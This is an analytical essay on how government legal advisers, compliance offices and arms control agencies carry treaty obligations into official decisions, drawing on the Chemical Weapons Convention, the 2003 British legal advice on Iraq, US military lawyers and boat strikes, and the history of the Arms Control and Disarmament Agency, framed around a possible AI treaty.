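# Government legal advisers and compliance offices as carriers of treaty obligations, and what they imply for an AI treaty

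## How treaty obligations reach routine government decisions

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds the state as a whole. Officials and contractors are the ones who mix chemicals, launch test missiles or approve shipments, and many of them will never read the treaties that bear on their work. Government lawyers, committees, licensing agencies and a lot of paperwork connect the treaties to these people's decisions. A *legal adviser* is a government lawyer who tells officials what international law requires, and a *compliance office* is a government or company unit that checks activities against legal obligations. A *carrier* is either of these, or any other person, office or procedure that brings a treaty obligation into a routine official decision.

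Legal advisers and compliance offices matter most where outsiders cannot easily see what a state is doing. That would probably be the case under an AI treaty. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but such images do not show what a laboratory is training a model to do, so the treaty would depend a good deal on officials inside each government.

Most of the experience so far comes from arms control and the law of war, and four treaties come up repeatedly. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects its parties to inspection. In August 2025, the BWC had 189 parties and the CWC had 193, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance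 With, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the Geneva Conventions' rules on the conduct of war, and its Article 36 requires parties to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon.

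### One obligation, from treaty to certification

Suppose an Air Force laboratory wants to test a new irritant gas that disables people without killing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement. Someone therefore has to decide whether the test is lawful, which isn't obvious.

The United States ratified the convention on April 25, 1997, four days before it entered into force, according to the Commerce Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Ratification created a duty toward other states but did not specify what chemical companies or laboratory directors had to do, so Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote rules for private industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook for companies, *Declaration and Report*, turns the duty to report into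 a numbered form and warns that the bureau will accept no other version. Congress has also made some federal funding depend on international law. A 1969 provision in the US Code chapter *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* bars federal funds for testing lethal chemical agents or any biological warfare agent abroad once the Secretary of State determines that the test would violate international law.

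In practice, the laboratory follows a Department of Defense directive, *Implementation of, and Compliance With, Arms Control Agreements* (2020), which applies to every part of the department. The head of each component, such as the Air Force, must seek *clearance*, the required agreement of an office, before any research, test, exercise or operation that "reasonably raises an issue" of compliance. A component that is unsure whether an activity needs clearance must ask for it.

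At the next level down, the Department of the Air Force assigns the work to particular posts. Program managers submit their documents to a policy division on the nuclear deterrence staff before each program milestone, and consult it again if a program change raises a new concern. The general counsel's office provides the main legal interpretation of the treaty. Base commanders designate a treaty compliance officer or a point of contact, who completes computer modules every year and rereads the base's plans. Training aids include checklists and briefings. By this stage, the treaty itself is fairly remote. A Department of the Navy order on readiness for chemical inspections lists the convention as reference (b), after one of the department's own instructions.

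If questions about the gas remain, the case goes to a compliance review group, a Pentagon committee that judges whether planned activities comply with a particular treaty. The group's chair sends a recommendation, with the reasoning and any separate views, to the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment. The under secretary can then certify that the test is consistent with the convention, which has 193 member states.

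This path is weakest at its start. Nobody outside the program has to see the gas until someone inside the Air Force concludes that the test reasonably raises an issue. The people who know the most about the test are usually the ones who want it to happen, and the rule about doubt helps only if somebody has doubts. Secrecy complicates the path further, because special access programs, which limit who may know of them more tightly than ordinary secrecy does, follow a separate route. Air Force units take arms control questions about these programs to security and investigative offices, and the Department of the Navy's *Implementation of, and Compliance With, Arms Control Agreements* (2018) gives them their own set of reviewing lawyers. Orders like these are evidence of what officials ought to do, not of whether they do it, and scholars disagree about what to expect.

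### Why the routine might hold

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, thinks that bureaucratic procedures help make governments follow international law. *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (Koh 1999) distinguishes four relations between a rule and conduct. Behavior may match a rule by coincidence, or people may conform to it when that is convenient, comply with it to win a reward or escape a penalty, or obey it because they have made it part of their own values. The movement toward obedience is *internalization*, which for a state means that an international rule becomes part of its own law, procedures and habits. Koh expects this to happen through repeated argument. Someone challenges a government before a court or another body, that body interprets the rule, and the government absorbs the interpretation. Legal advisers then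 acquire a mandate to keep policy in line with the law, agencies adopt standard procedures, and any departure from those procedures disrupts the work that officials have based on them.

Koh's most concrete example is a single Coast Guard interception. In 1988 a presidential proclamation widened the US territorial sea from three miles to twelve, and the Coast Guard built the new line into its operating procedures. By 1992 the United States was intercepting Haitian refugees on the high seas and sending them straight back, while those who reached territorial waters received a hearing. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to return its passengers. Then a senior Justice Department official learned of a legal opinion the department had issued in 1988. The Coast Guard consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore.

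So a document and a few lawyers changed what happened to those passengers. But the outcome depended on somebody noticing a four-year-old opinion, which is not quite the automatic habit that Koh describes. The routine also determined only where the line in the water ran. It did not end the general policy of returning refugees from the high seas, which the government was prepared to defend in court. Koh and his students sued to end that policy, relying on a statute they read as carrying out the United States' treaty duties to refugees, and lost in the Supreme Court.

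Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes came to a similar view from the study of organizations. He had been State Department legal adviser under President Kennedy, and she had been under secretary of the Air Force. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that no government has the capacity to reconsider the merits of every treaty each time it applies, so it is easier to follow the established rule unless circumstances have changed. Large bureaucracies also run on standing procedures, and a treaty, once adopted, adds to them. Opponents of the treaty remain, but they have to argue over the meaning of its words, because an official who proposes open violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion."

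If this is right, most noncompliance is not defiance. Chayes and Chayes attribute it mainly to ambiguous language and weak capacity, and add that large social and economic changes take time. Their evidence on capacity is good. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich states fall short as well. Iraq's nuclear weapons program drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where export controls should have been among the strongest in the world.

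The argument from ambiguity is less reassuring, because unclear treaty language leads to honest mistakes but also helps a determined agency disguise deliberate violations. The two authors concede that both are often present in practice. They also do not claim to have shown that states generally comply, since they believe nobody can measure the overall level of compliance. They assume a general tendency to comply because that assumption is useful to people who want to improve treaties.

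Realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, hold by contrast that a state signs the treaties that suit it, and writes its directives and staffs its offices accordingly. When a treaty becomes inconvenient, the government finds a lawyer with a different reading, rewrites the directive or withdraws. Hans Morgenthau, a leading postwar realist, wrote that in his experience states keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest. If so, a compliance office that blocks a project would show only that the leadership did not want the project very much. This position is hard to refute, partly because one can always name an interest afterwards that a state's action served. But it does yield a testable prediction that offices will give way whenever a powerful part of the government badly wants to go ahead.

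A different objection comes from within Koh's own line of research. Regina Jefferies (2021), in *Transnational Legal Process*, drew together work on the gaps in his theory. According to this work, the theory does not adequately explain how rules arise, which actors internalize them and by what process, or why states internalize some rules and not others. The criticism is serious for arms control because "the United States has internalized the CWC" might mean that State Department lawyers believe in the ban, that a compliance officer in Nebraska has finished the annual training module, or that a chemist drops a doubtful idea without being asked. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

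In *Transnational Legal Process and State Change*, Gregory Shaffer (2010) writes that legal norms "don't travel by themselves." People convey them, and people inside a country may block them or use them for other purposes. Shaffer attributes the uneven results to the rule's clarity and legitimacy, the receiving state's power, the intermediaries who bring the rule in, and how well it fits what domestic elites already want. His cases concern areas like bankruptcy law and water services, mostly in developing countries, so they offer little more than suggestions about what to look for in weapons laboratories. Jefferies would look in particular at officials' ingrained dispositions, the contest for authority among agencies, and the networks that connect the people involved.

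### A test of constraint

None of these theories can predict whether a given office matters. That takes evidence about particular offices and activities, and a standard for judging it. From here on, an office constrains an activity if officials stop, alter or delay the activity because of the office. It fails if the activity proceeds on a convenient reading of the treaty, or if nobody shows the activity to the office. The causal requirement is the hardest to meet. If a program ends for lack of money a month after a critical legal memorandum, the memorandum did not constrain it.

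"Convenient" also needs a definition, since treaty language is often unclear. Chayes and Chayes describe a case from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted a missile defense in space. Under the traditional interpretation of the ABM Treaty, on which Congress insisted, the United States could not test "components" of such a system. The Defense Department therefore created a legal unit, independent of the missile defense program at least in name, which checked every planned test against detailed in-house rules. Its lawyers concluded that the devices could not perform as components, usually because they lacked the power or had some other design limit. The Chayeses accept that the lawyers applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, outsiders could not necessarily observe the design limits, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same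 terms. This suggests that a reading is convenient if the state that adopts it would reject it coming from another party.

By that definition the missile defense rules look convenient, but the unit may still have constrained testing. The review changed the test if engineers cut a device's power to satisfy the lawyers, but not if the lawyers wrote their rules around devices the engineers had already designed. The account in *On Compliance* is consistent with both possibilities.

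The same difficulty explains why counting approvals cannot settle the matter. Two offices might each approve 98 proposals out of 100 for different reasons. In one, designers know the treaty well and fix or abandon doubtful ideas before submitting them, so nearly every proposal the office receives is lawful. In the other, the reviewers' careers depend on the programs they review, and they approve whatever they receive, which scholars of regulation call capture. Counting refusals is not much better, because an effective office may have very little left to refuse, while a captured one can refuse a few trivial requests without affecting anyone important. Neither count includes projects that were never submitted.

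More useful evidence would be a design from before and after review, a delay with a date and a stated legal reason, or a file that becomes public years later and shows what a program's sponsors left out. Cases in which powerful sponsors strongly wanted to proceed deserve the most weight, because those are the cases where Koh and the realists expect different outcomes.

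## Legal advisers in foreign ministries and armed forces

Government lawyers are most likely to face a leader who badly wants to go ahead when the decision is about using force. Treaties govern much of the use of force. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and the Geneva Conventions protect people who can no longer fight. A lawyer's ability to hold a government to these rules depends partly on administrative matters, such as who asks for the advice and when.

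### How advice enters a decision

Legal advice in the British Foreign Office usually reaches ministers as part of a paper from other officials. Sir Michael Wood, the ministry's chief legal adviser from 1999 to 2006, described the routine to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the official investigation of Britain's part in the Iraq war. He had about 27 lawyers in London and nine or so abroad. They attended the daily meetings in a crisis and helped to draft the papers that went to ministers, so a formal minute from a lawyer to a minister was exceptional. A lawyer who spotted a problem in a telegram, or even in a newspaper, would write to the officials concerned without being asked. When diplomats in New York were negotiating an ordinary Security Council resolution, they sent the draft to London every night and a lawyer there commented on it the next morning.

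This makes the lawyers' everyday influence hard to see. If a lawyer deletes a sentence from a paper before it reaches a minister, the minister will not know it was there.

*Statement of Sir Daniel Bethlehem QC* (2011), by Wood's successor, reported that the team had grown to around 35 lawyers in London and about ten elsewhere. The Legal Adviser had direct access to the Foreign Secretary and left most questions to the team, but personally handled a few "redline issues", including the use of force and military targeting. The government also needs the Attorney General's opinion on the use of force, so the Foreign Office does not have the final say. The Attorney General is both a minister and the government's chief legal adviser. Foreign Office lawyers normally write to the Attorney's office, a meeting often follows, and the Attorney then gives written advice. A minister who disputes a departmental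 lawyer's advice can ask the Attorney to settle the matter.

The American counterpart of Wood's office is the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, known there as "L". The president nominates its head and the Senate confirms the nominee. *Twenty-First-Century International Lawmaking* (Koh 2012), a lecture Koh gave while heading the office, describes its work on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting deployed American and Russian nuclear weapons. Its lawyers advised policymakers, worked on the wording during negotiations and helped steer the treaty through the Senate. Under a State Department procedure called Circular 175, officials need authorization before they negotiate or conclude a new agreement, and L must clear the request, which comes with a memorandum on the legal authority for the agreement. No comparable rule requires a president to obtain L's clearance before using force.

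The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advises the president and settles legal disputes between agencies. Requests for its opinions usually come from the White House or an agency's general counsel, and by long custom the executive branch treats the opinions as binding. They also protect officials who rely on them, because the department that gave the advice would have to prosecute those officials.

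A president can still choose which lawyers to follow when they disagree. In 2011 the United States kept bombing Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution, a domestic statute, allows for hostilities without congressional approval. The acting head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel thought the limit applied. Koh and the White House counsel argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", and President Obama sided with them. The episode is awkward for Koh's theory that legal advisers keep policy in line with the rules.

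Neither country routinely publishes this advice. Under Britain's law officers' convention, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has described it, the government does not disclose the Attorney General's advice or whether it asked for any. *Legal Opinion* (Sackman, 2024), a ministerial answer to Parliament, points out that governments sometimes publish summaries of their legal position. OLC chooses which of its opinions to publish, often years later. The secrecy has a sensible purpose, because officials are less likely to ask frank questions if they expect the answers to become public. But it also lets a government announce a lawyer's conclusion without disclosing the lawyer's doubts.

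### The British decision on Iraq

Until the autumn of 2002, the Foreign Office's lawyers thought the law on invading Iraq was simple. Iraq had not attacked Britain and was not about to. Nor was there a humanitarian emergency like the one Britain had cited to justify bombing over Kosovo in 1999. The only remaining basis was authorization by the Security Council, which had approved force in resolution 678 in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The lawyers advised that Britain would need a new decision from the Council. They also kept adding a sentence to policy papers saying that regime change was not a lawful reason for war, and Wood could not recall anyone challenging it.

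On November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. It gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and provided that the Council would "consider" any report of a further breach. The negotiators had left the text ambiguous to get every member's vote. If "consider" meant that the Council had to decide something, Britain still needed a second resolution before using force. If a discussion was enough, a breach by Iraq might revive the 1990 authorization to use force.

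Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, offered early on to advise whether war with Iraq would be legal without a second UN resolution. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* uses the government's own papers to reconstruct how that advice was handled. On November 11, 2002, Goldsmith told Jonathan Powell, Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff, that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legality of war without one. Powell suggested a meeting before Christmas. The government formally requested Goldsmith's advice on December 9 but told him not to reply immediately. On December 19 officials told him that, when the time came, it would help if he discussed a draft with Blair first. He gave Blair a draft on January 14, 2003, and, as instructed, did not send it to the foreign or defense secretaries. The Cabinet met two days later but did not discuss his views.

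Meanwhile Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, visited Washington and told Vice President Dick Cheney that Britain would be "ok" if it tried to get a second resolution and failed, as it had over Kosovo. Wood read the telegram reporting this conversation and wrote to Straw on January 24 that Kosovo was no precedent and that using force against Iraq without the Council's authority "would amount to the crime of aggression." Straw answered on January 29, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He argued that international law was an uncertain field, with no court to settle such a question, and that there was a strong case against Wood's view. Wood later told the inquiry that the absence of a court means governments and their lawyers have to be more scrupulous, because no judge is going to correct their mistakes.

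Goldsmith disliked the tone of Straw's reply. On February 3 he reminded Straw that government lawyers had a duty to give unwelcome advice, and that a minister who disagreed should ask for the law officers' opinion. Goldsmith had already drafted an opinion, but he did not yet have Blair's agreement to share it.

On February 6 Straw wrote to contest Goldsmith's draft advice. He argued that France, Russia and China had tried to make a second resolution compulsory and had lost, and that the Council's promised discussion was only "some procedural comfort". The Iraq Inquiry found that this considerably understated what Britain and the United States had conceded. On February 10 Goldsmith went to Washington, where American officials, including the State Department's Legal Adviser, told him that the United States would never have accepted a text that required a further decision. In a revised draft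 dated February 12, he wrote for the first time that "a reasonable case" could be made for going to war on the basis of resolution 1441.

In his formal advice of March 7, Goldsmith still called a second resolution the safest legal course. He wrote that he could not be confident a court would accept the reasonable case, though earlier attorneys general had approved military action over Iraq in 1998 and Kosovo in 1999 on arguments no stronger.

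The people who would have to carry out the order wanted more than this. Admiral Boyce, the head of the armed forces, asked for a yes or a no, and so did the Treasury Solicitor, a senior government lawyer, on behalf of the civil service. Goldsmith told the inquiry that both were in effect saying their people might be personally at risk if the war was unlawful. On March 13 he told his staff that "the better view" was that Britain needed no further resolution. He had no new legal argument and, by his own account, had answered a different question.

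Goldsmith's reasoning depended on Iraq having failed to take its final opportunity, which he treated as a matter for the prime minister. His office wrote to ask for Blair's view, and a private secretary replied the next day that Blair's "unequivocal view" was that Iraq was in further breach. On March 7 Goldsmith had stressed the importance of the weapons inspectors' findings, but neither letter mentioned them. When the Cabinet met on March 17, it had a short statement of the government's legal position but not the March 7 advice, which set out the arguments on both sides. None of the ministers who had read that advice asked why Goldsmith's view had changed.

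Elizabeth Wilmshurst, one of Wood's deputies, resigned on March 18. She had worked in the Foreign Office since 1974. She wrote to Wood, in a letter the BBC later published as the *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), that she could not "in conscience" go along with advice that the war was lawful without a second resolution. When the Foreign Office released the letter, it removed a passage in which she wrote that her view matched the office's consistent advice and, as she had understood it, the Attorney's opinion before March 7. Channel 4 News obtained the missing lines. The government called her resignation "an honourable course" in a statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (2005). Wood remained in his post for another three years.

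The Foreign Office lawyers failed to constrain the government. Wilmshurst told the Iraq Inquiry that all of them who worked on the question held the same view, and the invasion went ahead anyway. Their advice may have strengthened the effort to get a second resolution, but Straw and Blair gave mainly political reasons for wanting one. The interpretation Britain adopted also looks convenient. Wilmshurst objected that it relied on British and American accounts of what French diplomats had said in private, and that Goldsmith had not asked the French. Britain would hardly have allowed Russia to revive a twelve-year-old authorization to use force on similar evidence.

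The Attorney General, Goldsmith, had more power than the Foreign Office lawyers because Boyce wanted his assurance before committing British troops. His agreement therefore worked as a clearance. But the government asked for it when the troops were already deployed, "as if it was simply an impediment that had to be got over", in Wilmshurst's words. She thought that refusing so late would have given Saddam Hussein a massive public relations advantage, and that governments should get the Attorney's advice before they deploy substantial forces. Goldsmith denied that such consequences had influenced him. That may well be true, but it would have been much easier for him to refuse if the government had asked before deploying the troops.

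Britain has since written down more of what it expects from its government lawyers. Guidance issued in 2024 required them to call an action unlawful if no "tenable" argument for it could be put to a court, and applied the same standard to international law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General issues amended guidance for government lawyers on legal risk*. Policy Exchange, a think tank, complained that this allowed civil servants to instruct ministers. Peretz (2024), in *The Policy Exchange Paper on the Attorney General’s New Legal Risk Guidelines*, replied that government lawyers only advise. *Attorney General’s Legal Guidance* (Attorney General’s Office, 2026) replaced the 2024 guidance in September 2026. It keeps the reference to ministers' duty to obey treaties and asks lawyers to concentrate on solutions within the law. The Institute for Government, in *New government,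 new legal risk guidance*, finds the language on international law diluted but expects little practical effect. The 2024 standard would probably not have changed the outcome in 2003, since an Attorney General who saw a reasonable case for war would also have called it tenable.

### Lawyers in uniform

Military lawyers work much closer to operations than foreign ministry lawyers do. In the United States they are called judge advocates, and the most senior one in each service is its judge advocate general. They advise commanders on targets, detention and discipline, and take part in approving new weapons.

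Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, interviewed a small group of judge advocates who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan for *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010). Research on organizations had suggested four conditions that make an internal compliance officer likely to be effective, and she found all of them important to the lawyers' influence. The lawyers lived and worked with the troops they advised. They knew the rules and were committed to them. They had their own hierarchy, so a lawyer whose commander ignored the law could turn to a more senior lawyer. They could also attach consequences to misconduct through the military justice system.

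The study is plausible, but its evidence comes from the lawyers themselves, who have some reason to think well of their own work. A small set of interviews cannot show how often commanders ignored advice, or what the same units would have done without a lawyer. The study also concerns decisions in the field. A commander deciding whether to bomb a particular house may have several lawful alternatives and no strong preference among them, unlike a president who has publicly ordered a campaign.

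Civilian leaders have since put the independent hierarchy under pressure. Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with judge advocates' independent legal advice, but it does not guarantee their leaders' jobs. On February 21, 2025, the day President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was seeking new judge advocates general for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. The Army and Air Force incumbents lost their posts, while the Navy's had already retired. Hegseth said publicly that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That September, the Pentagon also approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department to serve as temporary immigration judges.

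Those events are public, so any colonel thinking of objecting to an order now knows what happened to the generals. The effect on lawyers' advice is harder to document, because a lawyer who decides to keep quiet leaves no record.

### The strikes on suspected drug boats

On September 2, 2025, Trump announced that American forces had struck a boat carrying members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. More strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. They had killed 234 people by September 30, 2026, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a press release from the ACLU, a civil liberties group that is suing for release of the legal advice on the strikes. Governments ordinarily arrest suspected smugglers, but the administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug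 cartels. If true, that would allow it to treat cartel members as enemy fighters.

The full argument is in an OLC memorandum that the government has kept secret. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) dates the memorandum to September 2025. The first strike came on September 2, so the written opinion probably followed it, though officials may have had earlier drafts or spoken advice.

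On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's three grounds for withholding the memorandum. He left open the third, a privilege for communications with the president, and gave the government until October 14 to submit the memorandum for the court to read and to account for everyone who had seen it. The ACLU quotes his finding that the Defense Department had treated the memorandum "as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes."

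But the commanders may never have read the memorandum. The Pentagon's general counsel told the court that it was in a secure room in his office, an answer that Engelmayer said "raises more questions than answers." General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had spoken of commanders who "rigorously follow" its guidance. Engelmayer pointed out that they could do so without seeing it if someone had passed on its conclusions. An officer who knows only the conclusions can't check the facts that the memorandum assumes or notice the limits of what it permits.

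The military lawyers' advice is known mainly from press reports. In November 2025 NBC News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the senior lawyer at the command responsible for the region had considered the strikes unlawful and that higher officials had overruled him. If the report is correct, the system worked as designed in that the lawyer gave an independent opinion, but OLC's opinion outranked it.

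A second account concerns the first strike, which left survivors in the water. The White House has confirmed that Admiral Frank Bradley ordered another strike, which killed them. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley first sought advice from the top lawyer of the Joint Special Operations Command. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. So a lawyer may well have been present when a very old and clear rule applied, and the strike still went ahead. If the lawyer objected, the admiral overrode the advice, but if the lawyer told him that the survivors remained lawful targets, the advice contributed to their deaths.

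Outside the government, the argument has moved from whether the strikes are lawful to what should be done about them. Maurer, a retired judge advocate, considers how a future administration might decide whom to prosecute in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026), and examines the legal responsibilities of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in *Can We Do This?* (2026). In *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder* (2026), Harrison thinks that Congress has missed the point by debating war powers and war crimes when the president is directing summary executions. After fifteen months, no legal office inside the executive branch had ended the strikes, and on December 1, 2026, Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, was still urging Congress to end them through the annual defense bill in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026).

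### Restraint or justification

One could conclude from Iraq and the boat strikes that lawyers merely supply reasons for what leaders have already decided. Other evidence supports this cynical view, such as CIA lawyers' approval of a project to build a biological bomblet despite the Biological Weapons Convention. The view also explains why leaders who care little about international law still want a legal opinion, since subordinates who fear prosecution will act more readily if they have one.

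This view leaves out the cases that never become scandals. Wilmshurst recalled that Straw had once rejected her advice on another subject, which she did not name, and that she went to his office, argued the point and prevailed. Dozens of such conversations could happen every year without anyone outside the ministry hearing of them, and an inquiry into a war is unlikely to find them.

In at least one well-documented case, a legal adviser restrained the top of the Pentagon. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsh interrogation methods for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, believed that they could amount to cruel treatment or torture, which treaties and American law forbid. He objected in conversation for several weeks without success. On January 15, 2003, by his own later account, he gave the Pentagon's general counsel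 an unsigned memorandum of his objections and said that he would sign it that day unless the methods were suspended. Rumsfeld suspended them within hours. The Pentagon then had a working group review the subject under an OLC opinion that defined torture very narrowly, over written protests from the services' senior military lawyers. But the list of methods that Rumsfeld approved in April was milder than the first.

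That meets the standard for constraint, because a named official stopped an activity on a known date for a legal reason. Wood had put his objections in writing at almost the same time, but they changed nothing. The difference probably came from the politicians' situations and had little to do with the quality of the legal argument. Rumsfeld could give way without losing much, and a signed memorandum would have been evidence against him if a prisoner died. Blair had an alliance and his own political future at stake, and he had another lawyer whose opinion outranked Wood's.

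Lawyers make unlawful options harder to pursue, sometimes by enough to matter. A leader willing to face that difficulty can usually find a more senior lawyer with a different opinion, and one who finds it too great can try to reduce it by replacing the lawyers. Requiring a lawyer's agreement before an operation begins helps only if the leader cannot then choose which lawyer to ask.

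## Arms control agencies and interagency compliance decisions

Government lawyers cover all of their state's obligations, so they have little time for any one treaty, whereas an arms control office works mainly on arms control treaties. Its staff include experienced negotiators, who may remember what the drafters meant by a disputed phrase, and scientists, who may notice that a laboratory's equipment does not suit its stated purpose. The office also takes part in the *interagency process*, the meetings and written procedures through which a government's departments agree on a common position. When the Defense Department proposes a test and no other department objects, the arms control office may be the only participant with a professional reason to bring up the treaty.

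Over 65 years, the United States has assigned arms control work to a separate agency, then to several State Department bureaus, and since July 2025 to one bureau.

### From a separate agency to a single bureau

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961, at President Kennedy's request. It never had more than a few hundred employees, but its director could advise the president as well as the secretary of state. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (2010) record the original reasoning that the country needed "a central organization charged by statute with primary responsibility for this field."

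ACDA probably had its greatest influence in its first decade. In the mid-1960s the State Department hoped to give West Germany a part in a NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union would not accept a nonproliferation treaty while that plan was under consideration. William Foster, ACDA's director, argued that the treaty was worth more than the fleet. President Johnson eventually let the plan lapse, and governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat* (2025), by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, argues that without ACDA the United States would have achieved neither that treaty nor the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The claim is stronger for the 1968 treaty, because President Kennedy wanted a test ban himself and sent a senior State Department official to Moscow to negotiate it.

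ACDA's separate status did not protect it when it lost political support. Some senators thought ACDA had conceded too much in the 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union, and the Nixon administration then replaced many of the agency's senior officials and cut its budget. In 1997, by Kimball's account, congressional Republicans forced the Clinton White House to shrink ACDA and fold it into the State Department. The merger took effect on April 1, 1999, and Congress deleted the sentence about a central organization.

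The work passed to a new under secretary for arms control and international security, known in the department as "T", with separate bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation, and verification and compliance. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged the first two, arguing that this would help keep unconventional weapons from terrorists. Some officials welcomed the change, while others saw it as a move to make treaties less prominent, according to Boese's *State Department Announces Reorganization*. Senator Joseph Biden had placed a hold on the plan, but a hold is a request to wait that does not bind the executive branch, and the department went ahead.

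The Obama administration moved several more offices into the verification bureau in 2010 and renamed it the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed combining arms control and verification. His position is defensible because officials who have negotiated a treaty may be slow to report that another country is breaking it. The department later renamed the bureau Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, dropping verification and compliance from the title.

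Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the two remaining bureaus into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation in July 2025. The official justification is efficiency. In Senate testimony titled *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, the current under secretary, DiNanno (2026), called the merger "long overdue" and complained that the old bureaus were often at odds. The same reorganization gave DiNanno the bureaus for counterterrorism and international law enforcement, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats whose responsibilities include AI.

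Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reports that current and former officials objected that one assistant secretary would now do the work of two, under a boss with many more subjects to follow. They also worried that job cuts and retirements could deprive the department of expertise. Rubio planned to reduce the department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and its staff in the United States by 15 percent, but these figures cover the whole department and don't include a separate count of the arms control specialists who left.

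Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former deputy assistant secretaries of state, disagree with the critics in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. They note that both bureaus had offices working on biological weapons, a division that was hard to explain to foreigners or even to colleagues. They think funding matters much more than the number of assistant secretaries, and that the main obstacle to arms control is Russian and Chinese indifference. Their argument is persuasive about negotiations but less so about American compliance, where a dispute between two bureaus can be useful because it brings a doubtful case to a more senior official's attention.

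### The right to attend

Because an arms control office cannot object to a program it does not know about, Congress in 1994 gave the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) a place in every interagency group that reviewed American programs with "a direct bearing on United States adherence" to arms control agreements. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress repealed that right when it abolished the agency. For almost eight months afterward, no arms control official had a statutory right to a seat in these groups.

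In November 1999 Congress created a replacement by requiring the secretary of state to designate an assistant secretary for verification and compliance, who takes part in all interagency groups that review American policies, programs or actions bearing directly on those subjects. But the U.S. Code now lets the president exclude the assistant secretary from any group on national security grounds. If a group handles exceptionally sensitive compartmented information, the secretary of defense, the secretary of energy or the director of national intelligence can do the same for the compartments they control.

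So the officials who run the most secret programs can keep the compliance official out of meetings about them. They must notify congressional committees in writing when they do this, which may discourage casual use. Such notices would normally be classified, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials have sent them.

Even when the assistant secretary attends, the statute gives that official no power to block anything. A 1975 law had also required ACDA's director to analyze how certain weapons proposals would affect arms control when other agencies sought money or legislation for them. Congress dropped that duty in 1994. Agencies must still give the secretary of state "full and timely access" to detailed information about such proposals, but nobody has to write the analysis.

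The 1999 provision was still in the U.S. Code in 2026, but it is harder to establish whether it works as Congress intended. In 2004, according to the U.S. State Department, the verification bureau co-chaired interagency working groups on compliance with the biological and chemical weapons conventions, among other agreements, and its staff joined negotiating delegations. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary in charge of the merged bureau, is the obvious person to hold the seat today, although it is unclear whether Rubio has formally designated him. Yeaw does do verification work on other countries. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes his trip to Geneva in February 2026 to present newly declassified details of the alleged test.

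### The annual compliance report

The president must send Congress a report on arms control compliance by April 15 each year. The State Department prepares it with the agreement of the director of national intelligence, after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report must include a detailed assessment of the United States' own adherence, covering the national security programs that raise questions, any substantive questions from the past year and any corrective action.

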